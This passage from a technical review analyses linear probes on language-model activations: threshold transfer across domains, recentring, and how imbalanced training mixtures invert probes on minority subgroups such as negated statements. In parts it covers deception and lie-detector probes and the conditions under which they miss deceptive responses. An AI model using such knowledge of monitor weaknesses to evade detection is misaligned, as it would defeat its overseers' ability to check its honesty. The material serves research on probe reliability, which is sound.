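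The difference-in-means probe's results fit this account. Bürger and colleagues fitted its bias after its direction, and it classified 90.5% of the clear role-play replies correctly, against 79% for logistic regression. But the two methods also compute w differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fitting the bias second. A cleaner test would fit logistic regression to centred activations, add the bias afterwards, and score it on the same replies. Bürger and colleagues did train a logistic regression on centred activations without a bias, and its direction separated statements about held-out topics about as well as TTPD's, but they do not report its score on the role-play lies.

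### Recent measurements of threshold transfer

Sadhu and colleagues trained difference-in-means probes on Llama-3.2-1B to detect violations of written rules in 20 regulatory domains, such as data protection and healthcare, and tested each probe on the other 19 domains, for a total of 380 pairs. AUROC averaged 0.952 within a domain and 0.943 across domains, and never fell below 0.79. A threshold set to flag 5% of compliant cases in one domain flagged a median of 7% in another, but 26–31% at the 95th percentile of pairs. With a midpoint threshold, accuracy fell from 90.3% to 88.0% on average, but to 55.6% in the worst cases. Averaging over domain pairs can therefore make a threshold look much more reliable than it is for some pairs.

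The failure can also depend on the direction of transfer. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect unsafe requests about images on one of two benchmarks, VSCBench or MSSBench, and tested them on the other. They set each threshold to flag 5% of harmless requests on the source benchmark. Probes trained on VSCBench flagged 1.7–13.6% of harmless requests on MSSBench, but probes trained on MSSBench flagged 55.0–79.5% on VSCBench.

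A small change in how a threshold is set can change how many deceptive responses a probe catches, even without new data. *Did you lie?* (2026) reimplemented a published deception probe and found that the released code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores for individual tokens. The published description instead averaged the scores over each response and allowed 1% false alarms. Following the description reduced the share of deceptive role-play responses that the probe caught from 96% to 73.2%.

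### Recentring and recalibration

If a researcher knows which subgroup each example belongs to, the simplest remedy is to subtract the subgroup's mean activation, or its mean or median score, before applying the threshold. This recentring needs no class labels if the classes are roughly balanced within the subgroup.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, whether 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, followed from their premises. The difference between the model's output scores for "YES" and "NO" is a linear function of its last activation, so it behaves like a linear probe that needs no training. This difference had an AUROC of 0.887, but it was positive for every conclusion, so the model always answered "YES". Recentring the differences by subtracting their median raised accuracy from 50% to 81.0%,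 the same accuracy as fitting a threshold to labelled examples. Estimating the offset from placeholder inputs gave only 55.9%, so the correction had to use real examples.

Recentring works less well when one label is more common than the other. If 80% of the negated statements above are true and the shift is −6, the true ones average −4 and the false ones −8, so the subgroup mean is −4.8. Subtracting it moves the average to +0.8 for the true statements and −3.2 for the false ones. Accuracy rises from 20% to 83%, but a threshold halfway between the two class means would give 98%. Subtracting the median would give only 70%, because it forces the probe to label half of the statements false. If we know that a fifth of the statements are false, we can avoid this by placing the threshold at the 20th percentile of the scores.

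If only the class shares change, a researcher can correct b by subtracting the training value of log(π₁/π₀) and adding the new one. This does not correct a subgroup offset.

The alternative is to keep w fixed and refit the threshold on a few labelled examples from the new data. Ben-Ami and colleagues refitted b by maximum likelihood on eight labelled videos, which raised accuracy on their second benchmark from 13.8% to 86.5%. Choosing the threshold that maximised the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate gave only 69.6%, because that criterion weights both classes equally and most windows were "not ready". On five other test sets with balanced labels, where the original threshold was already nearly right, refitting on eight videos lowered accuracy.

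The gain to 86.5% still leaves accuracy below the 86.9% that always answering "not ready" would score. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026), which corrects offsets in language models' answer scores, controls for this problem by shuffling the corrected predictions among the examples. This keeps the number of each label the same. If accuracy does not drop, the correction has only matched the label proportions.

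Reporting AUROC alongside accuracy shows whether moving the threshold could help. Even if a probe ranks examples perfectly within each subgroup, one threshold may not work for all subgroups. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) therefore measures ranking within matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests separately from threshold errors. If three such pairs score (1, 0), (11, 10) and (21, 20), with the harmful request first, every pair is in the right order, but no single threshold classifies more than four of the six requests correctly.

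### Why moving the threshold cannot repair a reversed ranking

Recentring adds the same number to every score in a subgroup, and recalibration moves the cut-off. Neither changes the order of the examples within the subgroup, so its AUROC stays the same.

Zhang and colleagues found this limit when they recalibrated their transferred probes. Resetting the thresholds on harmless requests from the new benchmark brought false alarms back to 4.2–5.1% on those same requests. But AUROC was only 0.48–0.67, and the probes caught 6.4–14.4% of unsafe requests. Choosing the threshold with the test labels raised the share caught to only 6.9–14.8%, while probes trained on the new benchmark caught 34.4–88.9%.

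Fitting a threshold helps even less when the ranking is fully reversed. When Villuri and colleagues told a larger Qwen3 model to answer "B" if a conclusion followed and "A" otherwise, the AUROC of its output scores fell to 0.03 with one order of the options. Accuracy with a fitted threshold was only about 50%, because the best threshold for such scores gives nearly every example the same label.

Recentring would make accuracy much worse. If the scores are Gaussian with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.03 means the class averages are 2.7 standard deviations apart in the wrong order. With balanced labels, a threshold halfway between them gives an accuracy of about 9%. A badly misplaced threshold can therefore keep accuracy at 50% even when the ranking is reversed, and correcting the threshold reveals the reversal.

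## How an imbalanced training mixture inverts a minority subgroup

A probe can learn a reversed ranking even when its training data is large, correctly labelled and independent of the test data. This can happen when the label affects the activations differently in two subgroups and one of them dominates the training set. The probe direction then mostly follows the majority and can point backwards for the minority.

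### The inversion condition

In each of two subgroups, such as affirmative and negated statements, the class difference is the true mean minus the false mean. The shared component is half the sum of the two class differences, and it points the same way in both subgroups. The reversing component is half the difference between them (majority minus minority), and it has opposite signs in the two subgroups. If the class differences are equally long, the two components are at right angles and can serve as coordinates. The majority's class difference is then (g, p) and the minority's is (g, −p), where g and p are the lengths of the shared and reversing components.

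Bürger and colleagues found both components in language models from several families. Their "general truth direction" points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. Their "polarity-sensitive" direction also points from false to true for affirmative statements, but reverses for negated ones.

Let π be the majority's share of the training data, and suppose that both subgroups have the same share of true statements. A difference-in-means probe then averages the two class differences in proportion to the subgroups' sizes:

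w = π(g, p) + (1 − π)(g, −p) = (g, (2π − 1)p)

The shared component survives in full. The reversing component partly cancels, and what remains of it depends on how far the majority outnumbers the minority. A subgroup's AUROC is below 0.5 when w·δ is negative, where δ is its class difference. For the minority,

w·δ = g² − (2π − 1)p²

so the probe inverts the minority when

**(2π − 1)p² > g²**

For the majority, w·δ is g² + (2π − 1)p², which is always positive. In a balanced mixture, π = 0.5 and w = (g, 0), so the probe inverts neither subgroup. If the training data contains no minority examples, π = 1 and the probe inverts the minority when p > g. If p < g, no mixture inverts the minority.

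The guarantee for balanced mixtures depends on the class differences being equally long. Let L₁ be the length of the majority's class difference, L₂ that of the minority's, and θ the angle between them. Inversion then requires an angle of more than 90 degrees and

π/(1 − π) > L₂/(L₁ |cos θ|)

If cos θ is −0.6 and the lengths are equal, the tipping point is π = 0.625. If the first subgroup's class difference is twice as long as the second's, the tipping point falls to about 0.45, so even a training set split equally between the subgroups inverts the probe's predictions on the second. A researcher with labelled activations from both subgroups can estimate these quantities before training a probe.

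The condition also assumes that the same share of statements is true in both subgroups. If 80% of the affirmative training statements are true but only 20% of the negated ones are, w also reflects the difference between the two subgroups' average activations, so the probe partly detects the word "not".

### Worked example: overall accuracy rises as the minority inverts

The figures in this example follow from the formulas, for an invented case with unlimited data. They are not measurements of a language model.

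Let g = 1 and p = 2, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction and equal numbers of positives and negatives. In the majority, positives average (½, 1) and negatives (−½, −1). In the minority, positives average (½, −1) and negatives (−½, 1). The threshold is halfway between the projected class means, which is zero here. Each subgroup's projected class means lie w·δ/2 from the threshold, and the scores have a standard deviation of ‖w‖, so accuracy is Φ(w·δ/(2‖w‖)).

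At π = 0.9, the probe direction is (1, 1.6), with a length of 1.89. For the majority, w·δ is 4.2 and accuracy is Φ(1.11), or 87%. For the minority, w·δ is −2.2 and accuracy is Φ(−0.58), or 28%.

| Majority share π | Probe direction | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Overall accuracy | Minority AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1, 0) | 69% | 69% | 69% | 0.76 |
| 0.625 | (1, 0.5) | 81% | 50% | 70% | 0.50 |
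| 0.75 | (1, 1) | 86% | 36% | 73% | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | (1, 1.6) | 87% | 28% | 81% | 0.20 |
| 1 | (1, 2) | 87% | 25% | 87% | 0.17 |

Overall accuracy rises steadily while minority accuracy falls. At π = 0.9, the pooled AUROC is a respectable 0.88. The training has worked correctly. The direction (1, 0), which treats both subgroups equally, would score only 69% on the same mixture, so the inverted probe is better by the usual measure.

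Most of the drop in minority accuracy occurs at mild imbalances. Accuracy falls by 33 percentage points between π = 0.5 and π = 0.75, and by only 11 more between π = 0.75 and π = 1. If a training set has no negated statements, adding enough to make up 10% of it would raise accuracy on them only from 25% to 28%.

With linear discriminant analysis, which uses the direction Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), the inversion starts at a higher π. Within each class, the majority and the minority lie on opposite sides of the reversing coordinate. This raises the variance along that coordinate from 1 to 1 + p²π(1 − π), and Σ⁻¹ divides the coordinate's weight by this variance. In the example, the tipping point moves from 0.625 to about 0.72. At π = 0.9, the direction is (1, 1.18) and minority accuracy is 33%, while overall accuracy is still 81%. At π = 1, the correction has no effect because there is no minority to add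 variance.

*Bias-inducing geometries* (Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues, 2022) gives exact results for a related model with training sets of limited size. The model is a single linear classifier trained on two overlapping Gaussian clouds, each with its own linear labelling rule. The derivation uses a non-rigorous method from statistical physics, but its results matched the paper's simulations. The smaller group's accuracy fell below 80% of the larger group's when the two rules were dissimilar and the groups were unequal in size. In the experiments where only the rules and the group sizes differed, the two groups' accuracies were equal when each group made up half of the data.

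Equal group sizes did not ensure equal accuracy when one group's activations were more spread out than the other's. A group with only 10% of the examples could have the higher accuracy if its variance was small. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues also found that a classifier trained on both groups did better on the smaller group than one trained on that group alone, if the groups' rules were similar enough and the dataset was not too small. In terms of the two components, extra majority data helps to estimate g, and this can outweigh the harm from a small p.

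### A spurious cue obeys the same equation

The derivation applies whatever distinguishes the subgroups. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) uses the example of a classifier that separates cows from camels, trained on photographs in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. The background is a spurious cue because it correlates with the label in training but may not elsewhere.

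Suppose the first subgroup contains the photographs whose background agrees with the label, and the second contains those whose background disagrees (cows on sand and camels on grass). The animal's shape contributes g to the class difference in both subgroups, while the background contributes p in the first and −p in the second. The share π is now the first subgroup's fraction of the training set, and the inversion condition is unchanged. If the background agrees with the label in 90% of training photographs and is twice as strong a cue as the shape, a difference-in-means classifier would get most cows on sand wrong.

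Marks and Tegmark describe such a cue for truth probes, suggesting that a model may represent the "close association" between terms such as "Beijing" and "China". This association agrees with truth in "The city of Beijing is in China" but disagrees with it when "not" is added. Consistent with this, the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gives a statement correlates with truth at 0.85 for statements about cities and at −0.63 for their negations. For Spanish vocabulary, the correlations are 0.95 and −0.89.

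The relative strength of the two components can also change between layers of a single model. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements about cities separate in the opposite direction from their negations. The two directions are at right angles in later layers and aligned in still later ones. If the class differences are equally long, the cosine of the angle between them is (g² − p²)/(g² + p²), so p is well above g in the early layers, equal to g where the directions are at right angles, and well below g where they are aligned. A probe trained only on affirmative statements should therefore invert on negated ones in the early layers, score about 50% on them where the directions are at right angles, and work where the directions are aligned. Measured transfer may differ from these predictions because real activations differ in more than two coordinates.

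### Marks's exclusive-or argument

Marks made a version of this argument in his post on exclusive-ors, for the case where the training data has no minority. Let a be the feature the probe should detect, such as truth, and b an unrelated feature, such as whether the statement starts with "Bob:". Suppose the model represents a along a direction v_a, and the exclusive-or of a and b, a⊕b, along a perpendicular direction v_(a⊕b).

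If b is false throughout training, then a⊕b always equals a, so the directions v_a and v_(a⊕b) both predict the label perfectly, and the probe learns v_a + v_(a⊕b). If b is true throughout the test data, a⊕b is always the opposite of a, so v_(a⊕b) predicts the wrong label. This is the case π = 1, with v_a as the shared component and v_(a⊕b) as the reversing one. If both are equally strong, their contributions cancel and the probe scores 50%. If v_(a⊕b) is stronger, the probe scores below 50%.

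Marks was troubled by how general the argument seemed. If language models represented the exclusive-or of every pair of features with equal strength, a linear probe should fail whenever any feature was constant in training but had a different value in the test data. In practice, probes often do transfer. His truth probe worked well on "Bob:" statements after training only on "Alice:" ones, though it transferred less well from affirmative to negated statements.

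Yet the model did seem to represent exclusive-ors. Marks's probes detected the exclusive-or of "Alice:" and "not" almost perfectly, though the model has no obvious use for it. A probe that uses only the two original features can reach 75% accuracy by answering yes whenever at least one of them is present, which is right in three of the four cases. On the scrambled copy of the network, the probe did not exceed that baseline. The effect may not be universal, because one reader who tried a similar experiment with product reviews on a different model also got at most 75%, though he had low confidence in the result.

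Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind whose claim about exclusive-ors had prompted the experiments, gave two replies. The first was that derived features such as a⊕b should be weaker than basic ones. A model might represent them only as a side effect of other computations, or put fewer resources into them because they are less useful. If v_a is twice as strong as v_(a⊕b), then g = 2, p = 1 and the probe direction is (2, 1). The average scores of the two classes then differ by 5 in the training data and 3 in the test data, so the probe is less confident on the test data but still ranks the classes correctly. Marks's plots support this reply. The word "not" and the name appeared in the first and third principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most), but their exclusive-or appeared only from about the sixth onwards.

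Shah's second reply was that this is an ordinary spurious correlation, between a and a⊕b. Marks accepted that description but thought the practical problem was different, because a researcher can balance a dataset for the word "China" but not for every logical combination of every feature a model represents. The algebra supports Shah, since the condition for inversion is the same whether the reversing component comes from a background colour or an exclusive-or. There are still too many combinations to balance, as Marks said, but this matters only for those strong enough to rival the feature of interest.

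Negation is probably such a case. In the cities data, the exclusive-or of truth and "not" is whether the city is in the named country, which a language model is likely to represent strongly. This may well be the basic feature, with the truth of the whole sentence derived from it. That would explain why Marks's probe still worked after a change of name but worked less well with a negation. Shah conceded that some exclusive-ors are better thought of as basic.

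The model may not need to compute an exclusive-or. Another reader suggested that a model represents a slightly differently depending on whether b is present, because the two features compete for some of the same components of the network. The class difference for a then changes a little when b changes, and half of that change is a reversing component. If the change is consistent, a probe can read a⊕b from it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that even randomly initialised networks make broad families of functions of their inputs linearly readable, so a successful probe does not show that the model uses the property. Inversion depends on the size of the reversing component, however, and not on whether the model uses it.

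### Logistic regression has a later tipping point

Logistic regression starts out in the same direction as difference-in-means. When w and b are zero, every example has a predicted probability of ½, so each contributes equally to the first gradient step. With balanced labels, that step changes w in proportion to μ⁺ − μ⁻. Nagarajan and colleagues identify this as the step in which gradient descent picks up a spurious cue. If the cue takes the values B and −B, the first step changes its weight by (2π − 1)B, which has the same form as the second coordinate of the difference-in-means probe.

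The forces then become unequal, because each is proportional to the gap between the label and the predicted probability, q. Examples that the probe classifies correctly and confidently have almost no effect, while misclassified ones keep nearly their full force. Suppose that w has reached (1, 1.6) in the worked example at π = 0.9. An average majority positive scores 2.1, so q is 0.89 and it moves w by 0.11 times its activation. An average minority positive scores −1.1, so q is 0.25 and it moves w by 0.75 times its activation. Each minority example now counts about seven times as much as a majority one. The majority still has nine times as many examples, so the reversing coordinate keeps growing slowly, but the shared coordinate grows almost four times as fast and w turns towards it.

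With unlimited data and no penalty on large weights, the numerical solution for the final direction has a tipping point of about π = 0.73, close to the value for linear discriminant analysis and well above the 0.625 for difference-in-means. A strong penalty or a short training run keeps every probability near ½, so w stays near the difference-in-means direction. The regularisation setting can therefore determine whether a logistic probe inverts a subgroup, at least when π is between 0.625 and about 0.73.

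Without noise, the minority should eventually recover completely. Nagarajan and colleagues consider a dataset with four distinct points. One coordinate always equals the label (±1), and the other is a cue (±B) that agrees with the label in a share π of the examples. On data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, logistic regression without a penalty converges to the max-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Here, that classifier ignores the cue for any π below 1.

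Getting there takes a long time. Nagarajan and colleagues analyse the exponential loss, which behaves much like the logistic loss and weights each example by e^(−margin), where the margin is the score multiplied by the label (+1 or −1). Let u be the contribution of the label coordinate to the margin and v the contribution of the cue, so that agreeing examples have a margin of u + v and disagreeing ones u − v. The forces on the cue's weight balance when πe^(−v) = (1 − π)e^v, which gives

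v = ½ ln(π/(1 − π))

At π = 0.9, v settles at about 1.1, while u keeps growing in proportion to the logarithm of training time. The disagreeing examples are classified correctly once u passes 1.1, so any inversion is temporary. But the ratio v/u falls only as one over the logarithm of training time, so the classifier can still fail on a test set where the cue is larger than in training.

Nagarajan and colleagues isolated this effect in an experiment with neural networks. They made a control dataset with equal numbers of images in which the cue agreed and disagreed with the label, then copied the agreeing images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. The copies add no new points, so they cannot change the max-margin classifier. Networks trained on the copied data still relied more on the cue than networks trained on the control data, and did worse when the cue changed.

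### When training accuracy hides the problem

In the worked example, a researcher could detect the inversion by checking training accuracy for each subgroup, because the probe misclassifies most of the minority examples it trained on. This check stops working when activations have more coordinates than the training set has examples, as in many probing studies. The probe can then fit the majority with the reversing component and memorise the minority examples individually.

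Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, studied this with image classifiers of different sizes. One task was to tell blond from non-blond hair in celebrity photographs, where blond men were the smallest group. In its worst group, the smallest network misclassified 12.4% of the training examples and 25.6% of the test examples. Larger networks reached zero training error in every group, but their worst-group test error rose above 60%.

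Their second task is closer to probing. They ran photographs of birds through a fixed, pretrained network, expanded its output into between 1 and 10,000 random features, and fitted a logistic regression to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. The smallest group was waterbirds photographed on land. With 90 features, the worst group's test error was 26.6%. With enough features to reach zero training error, it was at least 42.4%. In both tasks, average test error fell as the models grew.

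An error above 60% among blond men does not by itself show an inversion, because they all have the same label and a misplaced threshold could produce the error even if the ranking within the minority were correct. Showing that the direction is reversed requires minority examples with both labels. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also used synthetic data, where the subgroups differed only in whether the cue agreed with the label. With 3,000 examples, 90% agreement and a cue much less noisy than the true signal, the worst group's error was 28.5% for the best small model and levelled off at about 55% for large ones. When agreement was 50%, larger models no longer did worse.

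Their explanation is that large models tend to memorise as few examples as possible. To see why in a simplified case, suppose that every training example has a private coordinate of size 1 that no other example uses. The shared coordinate averages +1 for positives and −1 for negatives, with a standard deviation of 1, and the cue is exactly +1 or −1. The max-margin classifier uses the shortest weight vector w that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

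- A probe that uses only the cue, with a weight of 1, gives every agreeing example a margin of 1 and every disagreeing example a margin of −1. Each disagreeing example then needs a weight of 2 on its private coordinate, which adds 4 to the squared length of w.
- A probe that uses only the shared coordinate falls short of the margin for many examples in both subgroups, because the coordinate is noisy. Even with the best choice of weight, memorising the shortfall adds an average of about 0.46 per training example.

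With 1,000 examples, of which 50 disagree with the cue, the first probe has a squared length of about 200 and the second about 460. The shortest w uses both coordinates but puts about 1.8 times as much weight on the cue. It classifies every training example correctly but would get only about a fifth of new minority examples right, because their private coordinates did not appear in training.

Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the cue is informative enough and agrees with the label in at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples, the max-margin classifier's error in the worst group is at least two thirds once there are enough noise coordinates. On such data, a model without noise coordinates, trained to give each group equal weight, can keep that error below a quarter. When the data are separable, weighting makes no difference to the final classifier. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites later work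 that reached the same conclusion for common losses. *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (Kini, Oymak and Paraskevas, 2021) proposes a modified loss that changes the margins.

The failure can also occur without the extreme imbalance and noisy true signal that the proof assumes. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that the shortest separating w gets longer as it has to fit more examples, even when the true signal completely determines the label. Fitting the few disagreeing examples with the true signal and the rest with the cue can therefore take a shorter w than fitting all of them with the true signal. They tested this on images of handwritten digits, adding a cue that always disagreed with the label at test time. The max-margin classifier's accuracy fell as the cue's agreement with the label in training rose from 50% to 100%.

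*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest example of inversion, and it has fewer coordinates (300) than training examples (1,000). One coordinate was the label, +1 or −1. Another was a cue of +10 or −10 that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the other 298 were noise. A linear model could classify every example correctly from the label coordinate alone. Logistic regression reached 100% accuracy on the training data, but on new data it scored about 90% where the cue agreed with the label and about 30% where it disagreed. On a test set where the cue agreed 10% of the time, accuracy stayed below 40% even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

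Both labels occur equally often among the disagreeing examples, and the model has no bias term, so a misplaced threshold cannot explain the 30%. The model fitted the roughly 100 disagreeing training examples through their noise coordinates. In the construction Puli and colleagues use in their proof, the weights on those coordinates are proportional to the sum of these examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its example's label. These weights raise the margin of each disagreeing training example in proportion to the number of coordinates, d, but add only random noise that grows as √d to the margin of any other example. On new disagreeing examples, the noise averages out and the cue dominates, so the model can classify at most half of them correctly. The proof requires fewer than a tenth of the examples to disagree, a large enough cue, and enough coordinates for the number of disagreeing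 examples. The number of coordinates can still be smaller than the number of training examples.

A difference-in-means probe would do worse on the same data, but its training errors would reveal the problem. Its direction would be about (2, 16) on the label and cue coordinates, so it would misclassify nearly every example where the label and cue disagree, in both training and held-out data. Its training accuracy would therefore be about 90%, with all of the errors in the minority subgroup. Logistic regression makes no training errors, so only held-out minority examples can show that it has learned the cue.

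## Truth probes tested on negated statements

Negation is the best-documented case of an inverted truth probe. Adding "not" to a statement reverses its label and changes little else, so the original statements and their negations form two subgroups. For a probe trained only on affirmative statements, the inversion condition from the previous section is p > g, meaning that the reversing component is longer than the shared one. If this condition holds, the probe should rank negated statements backwards.

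### Accuracy below 50% on LLaMA-30B

The first clear results came from *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023). Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt a truth probe that Azaria and Mitchell had published earlier that year. They applied it to LLaMA-30B, an early open model from Meta with 60 layers, using the activation at the last word of each statement in layers 52, 56 and 60. The probe is a small neural network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, not a linear probe.

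They had seven datasets of affirmative statements, about animals, capitals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. They trained probes on six and tested them on the seventh, then on negations of its statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." About half of the negated statements were true. In their main tests, they trained ten probes for each dataset and layer and kept the most accurate.

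| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Companies | Negated companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 74.2% | 43.1% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 76.6% | 46.0% |
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 72.2% | 55.5% |

Five of the six scores on negated statements are below 50%, but some are stronger evidence of inversion than others. There were 550 negated statements about companies, so scores from random guessing would have a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points. The score of 43.1% is 3.2 standard deviations below chance, 46.0% is 1.9 below, and 55.5% is 2.6 above. The scores on negated facts would be 2.6 to 3.6 standard deviations below chance even if that set had only 200 statements. The probes therefore inverted on facts, and probably on companies at layer 52, but the score on companies at layer 56 could be close to guesswork.

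The probes tested on negated facts had not been trained on the affirmative facts, so their low scores can't be explained by near-copies of test statements appearing in the training set with the opposite label. A misplaced threshold is also an unlikely cause, because with evenly split labels it would normally leave accuracy at 50% or slightly above. If we treat the network's output as a linear score with Gaussian noise and a well-placed threshold, the accuracies imply that the average scores of true and false negated facts were a quarter to just over a third as far apart as those of affirmative facts, with false statements scoring higher.

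Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in slightly more general contexts. That would explain a score of 50%, but a score of 37% requires a feature that correlates negatively with truth among negated statements.

They then trained new probes on all seven affirmative datasets plus the negated statements from one topic, and tested them on the negated statements from the other topic. Accuracy rose to 52.6–60.1% on negated facts and 56.7–62.9% on negated statements about companies. They considered this surprisingly poor and took it as further evidence that the original probes had not found a representation of truth.

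This second test is harder to interpret than the first because it changed two things. It added negated statements to the training data, which should have helped, but it also added the affirmative version of every test statement, with the opposite label. A probe that memorises wording would get those test statements wrong. Negated statements about companies also made up only about 3% of the training set for the probes tested on negated facts, and such a small share would barely move the direction of a difference-in-means probe. The gain of 12 to 23 points on negated facts may therefore be partly due to the hidden layers, which let the network treat statements with "not" differently from the rest.

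### A feature whose correlation with truth changes sign

Marks and Tegmark proposed a mechanism that can explain scores both above and below 50%. Suppose a model linearly represents two features, f⁺ and f⁻. In one dataset, both correlate positively with truth. In a second dataset, f⁺ still does, but f⁻ correlates negatively. For statements about cities and their negations, f⁺ could be truth itself and f⁻ the close association between a city and a country. f⁺ supplies what this report calls the shared component, and f⁻ supplies the reversing component.

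The relative strength of the two features determines how the datasets look when plotted along their main directions of variation. If f⁺ is much stronger, true and false statements separate in the same direction in both datasets. If f⁻ is much stronger, they separate in opposite directions, and if both are strong, the two axes of separation can be at an angle. Marks and Tegmark saw all of these patterns. True and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated in the same direction in LLaMA-2-70B but in opposite directions in LLaMA-2-13B. At layer 12 of the 13B model, the axes for statements about cities and for their negations were roughly at right angles. In the smallest model, LLaMA-2-7B, statements clustered by superficial properties, such as whether they contained the word "eighty".

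Text probability is another candidate for f⁻. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country, which makes the sentence false. This explains the negative correlations between truth and log probability from the previous section, −0.63 for neg_cities and −0.89 for neg_sp_en_trans, the negated Spanish translations. With balanced labels and Gaussian scores, a correlation of r puts the class means 2r/√(1 − r²) standard deviations apart. A probe that measured only text probability would then have an AUROC of about 0.13 on neg_cities and 0.003 on neg_sp_en_trans.

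Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to detect probable text. Their "likely" dataset consists of 10,000 nonfactual passages that end in either the most probable token or the 100th most probable. These probes were accurate on affirmative Spanish translations, where probable statements are mostly true, but did worse than chance on other datasets, especially those where probability and truth are negatively correlated.

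Probes trained on true and false statements did better than this. In a comment on the LessWrong post *How well do truth probes generalise*, one of the two researchers cited the negative correlations and added that truth probes "still often generalize well" to the negated datasets. The accompanying results were for LLaMA-2-70B. Those probes cannot have been relying mainly on text probability, because their predictions would then have inverted on the negated datasets.

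The transfer was not complete, however. Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained on cities and neg_cities together had higher average accuracy on the other datasets than probes trained on cities alone, largely because they did better on neg_sp_en_trans. Seeing the word "not" in training could explain this gain, but it is less likely to be the full explanation because adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones also improved transfer. Neither of those datasets contains "not", and most of the test sets are very different from them. One would expect this improvement if the second dataset cancels a feature that has the opposite correlation with truth in the first.

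Cancelling a feature can also make a probe less accurate. In a later comment on the same post, the same researcher wrote that training LLaMA-2-13B probes on negated as well as affirmative statements usually seemed to make them slightly worse on other affirmative datasets. For example, probes trained on cities alone did better on Spanish translations than probes trained on cities and neg_cities. Similarly, in the previous section's worked example, a balanced mixture removes the reversing component but lowers the probe's accuracy on the majority. It remains unexplained why difference-in-means probes trained on cities and neg_cities did poorly on the 70B model, where the balanced mixture should have helped.

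### The general and polarity-sensitive truth directions

Bürger and colleagues turned this two-feature account into an equation and fitted it to activations. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. If μ is the mean activation of the dataset that the statement comes from, their approximation of an activation a is

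a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τs t_P

The vector t_G is the general truth direction, and t_P is the polarity-sensitive one. The true mean minus the false mean is 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. The shared component is therefore 2t_G and the reversing component is 2t_P, so g and p are twice the lengths of t_G and t_P.

The direction t_P follows the product τs. For statements about cities, this product is positive when the city is in the named country, whether the sentence affirms or denies this. Despite what its name may suggest, t_P does not indicate whether a statement contains "not". Bürger and colleagues fit a separate direction for that.

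Bürger and colleagues used layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each class. They estimated t_G and t_P by least squares from affirmative and negated statements on six topics, using the same number of statements from each dataset. To test the vectors, they held out both the affirmative and negated statements on one topic at a time. On the held-out topic, t_G had an AUROC close to 1 for both kinds of statement, while t_P had an AUROC close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. Memorised statements cannot explain this reversal, because the test topic was absent from training.

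The direction t_A, trained only on affirmative statements, is a combination of t_G and t_P. At layer 12, it separated true from false affirmative statements well but failed to do so for negated ones. The contributions of t_G and t_P roughly cancel on negated statements, so the probe is closer to guessing than to fully inverting its predictions.

To check that two directions are enough, Bürger and colleagues averaged the activations for true and for false statements in each dataset, then found the main directions in which these averages varied. One direction accounted for about 60% of the variance when they used only affirmative statements. When they included negated statements, two directions accounted for more than 60%. One had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with t_G, and the other 0.97 with t_P. Adding German translations and statements joined by "and" or "or" did not produce a third important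 direction. LLaMA2-13B and models from the Gemma and Mistral families gave similar results.

Two findings limit how far the equation applies. True and false "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated along t_G but not along t_P, so LLaMA3-8B does not seem to treat "smaller" as a negation of "larger". Bürger and colleagues also removed both directions from the activations for statements about cities, and a probe could still separate the true statements from the false ones. Individual topics evidently have their own features that correlate with truth, and a probe trained on one topic will use them too.

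A direction that works on negated statements may still be unreliable in other contexts. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), a later study that Bürger co-authored, tested eight published probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes failed to flag the falsehoods reliably, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came under the same persona prompt.

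### Inversion in early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct

The studies above mostly examined one layer or a few. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at every layer of four models. They give the most detail on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and 4,096-dimensional activations.

For each layer, they took the activation at the final full stop, subtracted the training mean and fitted a logistic regression without a bias term. They split the 1,594 statements in the cities dataset into 1,116 for training and 478 for testing, and split neg_cities in the same proportions. They measured transfer by AUROC, so a misplaced threshold could not affect the results.

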